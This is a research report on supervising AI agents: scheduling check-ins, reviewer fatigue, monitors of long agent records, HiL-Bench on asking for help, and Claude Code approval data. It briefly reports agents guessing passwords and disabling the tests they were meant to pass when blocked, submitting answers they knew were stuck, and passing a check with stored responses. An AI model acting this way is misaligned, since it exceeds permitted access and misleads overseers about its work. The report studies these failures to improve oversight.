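After step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. The check takes one unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, in which case the person diagnoses it, the agent redoes it, and both are back where they started:

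V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.53

After step 3, there are two options. The first is a single check at the end. Step 4 is the first to fail with probability 0.15, which takes one unit of diagnosis and two of redoing. Step 5 is the first to fail with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, which takes two units of diagnosis and one of redoing:

V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), which gives V(3) = 2.39

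The second option is to add a check after step 4:

T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) = 2.96

The single check is better because the extra one takes a full unit and saves only about 0.43 on average. The program repeats this comparison for each earlier state until it reaches the start of the task.

The right number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule for a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. When each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly once the success rate passes 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is best. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

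Agents have become much more reliable, but their tasks have also become longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time still has a 95% chance of making at least one error in a 300-step job. More reliable agents need checks less often, but a long enough job will probably still need some before it ends.

The success rates can come from benchmarks at first and from experience later. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting successes and failures for each kind of step. For example, an agent that starts with nine successes and one failure has an estimated success rate of 90%. Ten more successes raise it to 95%, and the agent then checks in less often. They haven't tested this with users.

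### The test with 48 people

The main experiment compared the calculated schedule with a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants supervised simulated agents in three kinds of task. The researchers scripted the runs to control how long the agent took and which mistake it made, such as picking up a tomato instead of an onion. Participants saw both schedules for each task, with the mistake in the same place. Each person also had a seventh run with no mistake, so they wouldn't expect one every time.

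| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Overall, the average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time on confirmations in total, but each one was 38% shorter because it covered only the latest steps. They also spent less time diagnosing errors and waiting for the agent to redo work.

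The time saved depended on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the final check would have caught the error almost as soon.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most said the checks didn't disrupt them. But people wanted fewer checks on tasks that looked easy, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at these tasks and the checks saved the largest share of time on them.

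The experiment is good evidence that some intermediate checks are better than none when an agent is going to make a mistake. It provides less evidence about whether anyone needs the calculation, because no participant tried a simple rule such as checking every four steps. Zhou and colleagues did simulate randomly placed checks, and with the best number of checks, these schedules took only slightly longer than the calculated one. So in these tasks, most of the benefit came from having about the right number of checks. Exact placement probably matters more when some steps are much riskier than others, but here every step within a task had the same assumed success rate.

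The saving would probably also be smaller in everyday use. All six runs that each person used to compare the schedules contained a mistake, but at the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would contain none. Intermediate checks only add time to runs without mistakes.

The tasks were short, too, and participants sat in front of a page showing that the agent was working. Waiting for the agent accounted for 78% of the total time. Someone doing something else loses little time while the agent runs but more when it interrupts them. The office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study took, on average, more than twice as long to return to what they were doing after an e-mail alert as a whole run took in this experiment.

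The model accounts only for time. An agent might delete the wrong file in a second, and the time needed to redo the work doesn't reflect whether anyone could recover the file. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### When a check can miss the error

The model also assumes that a person who checks always finds the error. But even in the first study, participants failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel choices that were debatable rather than clearly wrong. In the other three, people saw that the Overcooked result was off but couldn't find the step that had caused it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output, yet never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

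This report's own calculation below allows for missed errors. An agent on a long task stops every T minutes for a check that takes c minutes. Errors occur at random at a rate of r per minute, and each one spoils all the work after it until someone catches it. Each check catches an outstanding error with probability q, regardless of what happened at earlier checks.

On average, an error arrives halfway through an interval, so it spoils T/2 minutes of work before the first check. Catching it takes 1/q checks on average, which means 1/q − 1 further intervals of spoiled work. The total loss per minute of work is therefore

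c/T + r × T × (1/q − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The best interval is

T = √( c / (r × (1/q − 1/2)) )

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and the agent makes one error every 240 minutes.

| Chance that a check catches an error (q) | Best interval | Work spoiled per error | Total loss per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 minutes | 19 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
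| 0.8 | 31 minutes | 23 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 0.5 | 22 minutes | 33 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| 0.25 | 14 minutes | 50 minutes | 25.1 minutes |

If people catch only half the errors, they should check nearly twice as often as if they caught them all. As with the formula for replanning, a rough answer is good enough, because halving or doubling the best interval between checks raises the total loss by only 25%.

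The formula counts a minute of the person's attention as equal to a minute of the agent's work. Most people would value their own time more highly. If one of their minutes is worth four of the agent's, c rises from 3 to 12 and every interval in the table doubles.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a second check is as likely to catch an error as the first. People often miss an error for a reason that still applies the next time they check. In the billing job, an engineer could read the step about saved cards five times without seeing the error.

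Suppose instead that the reviewer always catches half of all errors and can't see the other half. The average catch rate at a first look is still 50%, but extra checks help with only half the errors, so the best interval is √(4c/r), or about 54 minutes. The same catch rate can therefore be a reason to check much more often or somewhat less often than with a perfect reviewer. The errors this reviewer can't see need a different kind of check, such as a test transfer of one card or a review by someone who knows the provider.

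Missed errors would also distort the success rates the scheduler learns from experience. The scheduler would count an unnoticed failure as a success, raise its estimate of the agent's reliability and move the checks further apart.

People can make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested the effect on coding agents that handled chains of twenty requests, each building on earlier ones. Randomly rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of work the agents completed by at most 2 percentage points, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code still passing. But rejecting every second correct submission cancelled most of the benefit of having a supervisor.

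In those chains, a false alarm did much less harm than a missed error. A request was far more likely to fail if it built on a mistake, but once someone had repaired the mistake, later requests did as well as if it had never happened. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* therefore advises users to try out a piece of work just before the next request depends on it. Timing checks by dependency rather than by a fixed schedule is useful for an agent whose plan shows which steps depend on which.

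### The same rule for saving a computer's work

With perfect checks, the formula becomes √(2c/r). Computer engineers have long used the same rule to decide how often a program should save its state. A program that crashes has to restart from its last save, so saving more often reduces the work lost but takes more time.

Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the rule for crashes that arrive at random:

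best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

At one computer centre, saving took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so the rule gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have relied on the rule for fifty years.

A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's error spoils the work done between the error and the next check. The average loss in both cases is half an interval, so the same formula applies.

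Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once. Some computer errors are silent, meaning that the program carries on with corrupted data. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) found that the rule still works as a first approximation when detection is late. The delay adds a constant loss per error however often the program saves, so a slow error detector barely changes the best interval between saves. With human checks, the delay depends on the interval, because each miss leaves the error in place for another whole interval. A low catch rate therefore shortens the best interval between check-ins.

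### When more checks make people less attentive

Unlike a computer saving files, a person may become less careful with repetition and not read the thousandth confirmation request at all. If the catch rate falls as checks become more frequent, the advice to add checks when the catch rate is low can backfire.

Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction T/(T + 38) of errors, where T is the number of minutes between checks. With checks 38 minutes apart, the reviewer catches half the errors. A designer measures that 50%, puts it into the scheduling formula and moves the checks to every 22 minutes. The reviewer now catches only 37%. With that new rate, the formula gives 18 minutes, and the catch rate falls to 32%. If the designer keeps measuring and adjusting, the interval settles at about 16 minutes, with the reviewer catching 29% of errors.

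By this report's calculation, the total loss rises from 19 to 23 minutes per hour of work as checks become more frequent. The original interval of 38 minutes was the best one. The reviewer's lower attention cancelled any benefit from checking more often. To avoid this, a designer would have to measure the catch rate at several intervals, perhaps by planting known errors, instead of measuring it once and treating it as fixed.

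In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a similar effect for approval prompts. A program scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. In one version, the simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The safest policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

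These percentages are for an invented reviewer who never recovers from fatigue, and Turan notes that the pattern follows directly from that assumption. The best rate also depended on how many requests the reviewer could handle before tiring, and it rose to 72% when that number was 50 instead of 25.

Some evidence suggests that real reviewers change in this direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code changes written by agents. Among those whose approval rate shifted by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. The effort reviewers put into comments suggested habit more than learned trust in good agents. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Measured catch rates, covered in the discussion of Claude Code, are a more direct test.

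### Finding the decisions that matter in a long record

What the agent shows the person also affects how long a check takes and how much it catches. After several hours of work, an error may lie in one decision among hundreds of actions. A second language model could read the record and pick out the decisions a person should look at.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well monitors do this in software work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

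- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from a program's specification. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer settles.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program that contradict its specification, although all its existing tests still pass.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session that stops just before the user objected to something. It has to identify the decision the user was about to object to.

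FeedbackTrace comes closest to addressing when to check in. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The best model, working from the ordinary record, pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of sessions.

Averaged over three of the models, this success rate fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions (median length about 9,500 tokens) to 42% in the longest third (median about 86,000 tokens). An overnight job can produce a much longer record than that.

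The researchers then reorganised the record before the monitor read it. Software that used no language model grouped each request from the user with the actions the agent took in response and what it reported afterwards. It also linked related tasks. These changes raised the best result from 55% to 61%, and the average for the longest sessions from 42% to 53%.

These scores probably understate what monitors can do, because six of the eight models ran with reasoning off and the other two with it set to low, and stronger models are now available. But a monitor that misses 40% of the decisions users object to would not be reliable enough to justify cancelling scheduled checks. It could still make those checks more useful by marking which decisions the person should review first.

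Sun and colleagues also built their method into OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a connection test had passed by reusing stored responses instead of contacting the live service. In another, a new method had beaten the old one after receiving a larger search budget. Codex disclosed these problems only with the added reviews. Five selected cases show that the idea can work, but not how often it would find a problem or raise a false alarm.

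People also struggle to find these decisions on their own. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another traced an invalid experiment to one wrong condition in the code, and noticed the problem only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

Atlas, a decision-tree system, gives the agent's reasons for ruling out a direction. In a 14-person comparison, the average run lasted 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. It also had 22 postponed options and six that the agent had ruled out.

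The ordinary chat workspace contained the same decisions, but people had trouble finding them in the log. Their median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 3.8 with the chat and 6.0 with Atlas. Reported workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Rearranging the record made reviewing it feel much easier.

But Suh and colleagues measured people's impressions, not whether they found more errors. Both reviews also had the same 20-minute limit, so the study can't show whether Atlas makes a check quicker. The best interval between checks depends on which of these Atlas improves. In the example above with a 50% catch rate, halving the length of a check would shorten the best interval from 22 minutes to about 15, while raising the catch rate to 80% would lengthen it to 31.

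Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A person who confirms work from the agent's summary can miss this kind of failure.

Another participant wanted the agent to stop before committing to important decisions. A tree drawn after the run comes too late for that, so the agent, or a monitor watching it, would have to recognise those decisions in time to ask.

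## HiL-Bench: whether agents know when to ask for help

An agent has to notice that a fact is missing before it can ask about it. In April 2026, the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, which tests this skill by removing facts from tasks that agents can otherwise solve and letting the agents question a simulated person. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes the code of real software projects, and half come from BIRD, where an agent answers questions by writing database queries (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*).

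### Gaps that appear only during the work

Trained annotators gave each task three to five gaps, 1,131 in all.

| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A query must cover "countries in the Middle East", and people draw the region differently |
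| Contradictory information | 22% | A question asks about northern California but names schools in the south |

Each gap had to make a correct solution impossible, and the missing information had to be too hard to guess. A missing number of retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would guess three, but a missing timeout in milliseconds does. The information also couldn't appear in any file the agent could read.

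Trinh and colleagues then checked that every task required the missing information and wasn't too hard for other reasons. Models with nobody to ask had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all of that information in advance.

The simulated person is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, with a list of the task's gaps. If the agent asks about one of them, Llama gives a prepared answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". According to human labels, 97% of the questions Llama answered were relevant, and it answered 91% of the relevant ones.

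Agents discover most of the gaps only after they start work. Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the descriptions of the database tasks and ask questions, but without access to the databases and business documents. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the task description. A round of questions before the work, as in Magentic-UI, would therefore have missed most of these gaps. But the annotators chose gaps that would stay hidden at first, so the experiment doesn't show how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

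### Question precision, gap recall and Ask-F1

The benchmark scores an agent's questions with two fractions and a combination of them:

question precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

gap recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asked one good question and stopped would have 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. Neither agent would pass the task, because passing requires the answer to every gap.

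### What models did when they could ask

In the main experiment, a model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
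| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Pass rates fell so far partly because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it passed. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 would pass less than 1% of the database tasks, but it passed 17.3%, so the gaps it found were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

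Every model found less than 40% of the gaps in the coding tasks, whereas Claude and Gemini found about 60% of those in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to models' knowledge of many common programming patterns, which they use to fill gaps without noticing them. There is no such pattern for some gaps in the database tasks, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop.

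Another language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type, and each family of models had its own pattern:

- The GPT models mostly acted with confidence on false beliefs, and asked only one or two questions per task. In one run, the business documents stated that a certain column didn't exist in the database, and GPT-5.4 used it anyway.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task on average, many of them too broad to target a gap.
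- Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer all the same. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45% of one category of its database failures. That figure comes from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask, but the share was still 40% when it could ask. Each is a percentage of just 20 runs.

### Rewarding a model for useful questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

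These numbers imply a threshold for asking, much like LookOut's. In a task with four gaps, a successful question earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted one loses 0.1. The model therefore does best by asking whenever its question has more than about a 15% chance of targeting a gap. A company whose staff have little time for questions would want a larger penalty for wasted ones.

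*HiL-Bench*, Scale's shorter account (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on coding tasks, and that pass rates rose too. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about code, and vice versa.

The model may have learned a general skill, as Trinh and colleagues conclude, but each test used only 30 tasks, and both domains share the same simulated person and the same rules for making gaps. Every task also contains at least three gaps, so the model could have learned that there is always something to ask about. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

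*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes training an assistant without a list of planted gaps, by rewarding questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal rather than questions that merely sound fluent or polite.

### Newer models pass most of the tasks

Models have improved a great deal since April. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

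These scores are almost certainly pass rates. GPT-5.3 Codex has 4.3% in the ranking, which matches its overall pass rate of 4% in the paper, not its Ask-F1 of 28%. But Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% in the ranking and 24% in the paper, so Scale probably changed something about the test in between. Within the ranking, Fable 5.2 passes twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. By the same rough calculation as before, passing 77% of tasks would require a gap recall of nearly 80%.

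A pass rate doesn't show how many questions an agent asked, so some of these models may have reached theirs by asking a lot. Newer models may also have trained on some of the tasks, since two-thirds of them are public.

HiL-Bench's instructions also make asking easier by telling the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out for itself. Without such a prompt, older models hardly asked at all.

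### How much the prompt matters

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports until they lacked important details. A simulated user had the full reports. When the instructions required the coding agent to question this user, it solved up to 74% more bugs than with the short reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4, when required to ask questions, reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full reports.

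The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened report and let them decide whether to ask for help. In one prompt, they mentioned that the agent could ask questions, and in another they stressed that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Short reports with no question, mild prompt | Short reports with no question, strong prompt | Full reports with a needless question, strong prompt |
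|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger wording improved Claude's judgement, but it made Llama ask about almost everything and made DeepSeek ask less. A designer who writes "ask if unsure" into a prompt therefore has to test how it affects the particular model.

The experiment counted only questions asked in the agent's first three turns. This is a serious limitation because the best questions tended to come after some exploration. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it couldn't determine from the code. Qwen, when required to ask, began asking immediately and needed about six questions to learn roughly as much.

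A designer can also assign a separate agent to notice gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that this raised the share of vague coding tasks solved from 61.2% to 69.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model. The separate agent asked less on simple tasks than on complex ones.

### Asking only what would change the program

Noticing that the instructions leave something open isn't enough, because they leave thousands of things open. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConTRA*, keep a question only if different answers would make the program behave differently. Their method has five steps:

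1. The model writes a long list of possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and questions that the instructions already answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on some input. A group's result counts only if at least two of its three programs agree, so one faulty program can't make a question look important.
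5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and after each answer checks which ones it still needs.

Suppose the instructions call for a function that averages customer ratings. The question "What should it return when there are no ratings?" is kept, because one group of programs returns zero and the other reports an error. All six programs return the same averages, so "Should it use a loop?" is dropped.

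Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 vague programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Averaged over four models, 45% of its questions matched one on the benchmark's list, and they covered 38% of that list. The method's F1, calculated much like Ask-F1, was 41.2%. The next best method, the separate agent from *Ask or Assume?*, scored 27.3%, only two points more than prompting the model to ask. So that agent's benefit may depend heavily on the kind of task.

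Running the programs accounts for a fairly small part of the gain. With GPT-5-mini, F1 fell from 35.4% to 32.6% without this test, and to 26.7% without the check after each answer. The test also discards some good questions, since recall was higher without it.

The method could discard important questions in the billing job. Whether the company wants to keep its old card tokens doesn't affect the next charge, so programs written under either answer would produce the same charges. The difference would appear only when someone needed a token that the agent had deleted. The method also asks all its questions before it writes the final program, so it can't ask about gaps discovered during the work.

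### Carrying on too long and handing over too early

A gap in a HiL-Bench task usually produces no error message. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied obstacles that do produce error messages. They took 102 repair tasks that agents could solve and broke the working environment in one of twelve ways, such as making the source code folder read-only. Some faults needed outside help, while others cleared up if the agent tried again.

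For each fault that wouldn't clear up, they defined what the agent had to see before it had enough evidence to hand over. With the read-only folder, the agent must have an edit refused and then either find that another account owns the folder or fail to change the permissions. An agent that keeps trying after that is classed as over-persistent, and one that stops before making reasonable attempts is classed as handing over too early.

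Eight models had up to 80 steps per task. In tasks that they could not complete without outside help, they had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until the steps ran out. In some runs, the agent guessed passwords or disabled the tests it was meant to pass. Every unsafe action that the researchers detected in these tasks came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

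Chen, Zhao and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions to use it for lasting faults. The average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and the share of runs that used up their steps fell to 6.7%. Unsafe actions fell from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%. The agents could already stop and report that they couldn't verify their work, so the option to stop wasn't enough by itself. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

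The tool also caused some early handovers. In ten runs, the agent gave up with nothing done when a third attempt would have worked. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. The researchers added a program to the harness that looked for sequences of errors that suggested a run was blocked, and reminded the model to review what it could still do. The share of blocked runs that ended in a handover rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The model could continue once the fault was repaired after a handover, and its success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its results on tasks without faults barely changed. However, a program like this needs an error to detect, so it would not help with an undefined pit stop.

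Even when an agent stops at the right time, it leaves someone else with a half-finished job. A language model judged that 74% of the handover messages gave a person enough information to act. Nearly all the others included the fault and the help needed but left out some of what the agent had already done or checked.

### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 counts a yes-or-no question the same as a request to study two conflicting specifications, even though the second takes the person more effort. The simulated person also fills in at most one gap per question, so an agent that puts four questions into one message gets one answer. A real person about to leave the office would much rather get all four questions in one message than in four separate ones.

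HiL-Bench also counts all gaps equally. That makes sense there, because any gap is enough to fail a task. In real work, though, a wrong guess about a report's layout does far less harm than a wrong guess about which customer records to delete. Agents may not make this distinction well by themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups, including Claude Code and Codex, on vague instructions for running software systems, and found that hints about how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour.

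The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the answer and replies at once. If a person got one answer in ten wrong, an agent that asked about all four gaps in a task would have a 34% chance of building on at least one wrong answer. The benchmark can't reward an agent for checking a doubtful answer or for finding other work while it waits.

The score also doesn't depend on when the agent asks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by withholding a piece of information and supplying it at a set point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was the goal of the task.

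| When the agent learned the goal | MCP-Atlas (short tasks with many tools) | SWE-Bench Pro (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

An answer lost most of its value by 30% of the way through the short tasks, but was still worth a lot near the end of the coding tasks. Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but their coding results contradict this. Coding agents can probably still rewrite their work late in a run. Each figure is based on only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the ups and downs in the coding column may be chance.

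Late answers still led to wasted work in the coding tasks. When the answer came 10% of the way through, the agent had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent didn't take. When it came at 90%, the average was 10.4. Neither the pass rate nor Ask-F1 measures this wasted work.

It would be better to measure how long an agent takes to ask from when it first has evidence of a gap, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues do for faults, than from the start of the task, because Opus 4.6 found few gaps before it had looked at the databases. A good measure would also count the work that the answer later makes useless. Suppose two agents each ask four questions and find all four gaps, one of which becomes visible at step 20. The first agent asks about that gap at step 22, while the second asks at step 80 and then has to discard 45 steps. Both have an Ask-F1 of 100%, but if each step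 takes a minute, the second has wasted 45 minutes.

The measure would also need to include the person's time, or it would favour an agent that interrupts whenever anything is unclear. If answering takes two minutes and a minute of the person's time is worth four of the agent's, a question has to save more than eight minutes of agent work on average to be worth asking. An agent with three small doubts could do better by continuing to work and asking about all three together later, as long as it can undo every step it takes in the meantime.

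## Claude Code: what happens when people are asked to approve each action

Real people get bored of answering questions, unlike HiL-Bench's simulated person, who answers every one immediately. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked its user for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. There is a large set of figures on how real users respond to such requests. Anthropic sells the agent and collected most of the figures itself, so it matters how the company obtained each one.

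### How long it runs and who stops it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each run from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

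Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of runs, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed runs. The table shows the most common reasons.

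| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
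| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The usage data also can't show which questions the agent should have asked but didn't, which HiL-Bench measures.

### Approving less and watching more

Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving actions to monitoring as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

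The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but in the other 91% of runs, the user may have watched closely and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that is the default setting.

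Longer runs also give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ in the same way, new users interrupted about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This comparison is rough because expertise at a task isn't the same as long use of the product, but experienced users may not be interrupting more often per action.

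Outside Anthropic, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents during the work, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. But one interviewee said it was impossible to follow what several agents were doing in parallel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people often can't keep up when watching an agent in real time. None of these sources measures how many mistakes users catch while watching.

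### Whether people could leave the agent alone for longer

Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it notes that the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which it takes to mean that users' trust and ambitions were changing as well as the models. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

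The steady growth shows that people allowed longer runs, but not that those runs went well. The staff figures cover results, but only for employees of the company that builds the model, and Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Better models could also have caused both changes, in which case people may have given the agent more freedom about as fast as it became able to use it. A stronger test would randomly assign some users' agents to run longer between check-ins and compare the finished work.

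METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete nearly five-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. Anthropic contrasts this with its own Claude Code data, where the 99.9th percentile run lasted about 42 minutes. It acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's hours measure task difficulty and METR's tests have no real-world consequences.

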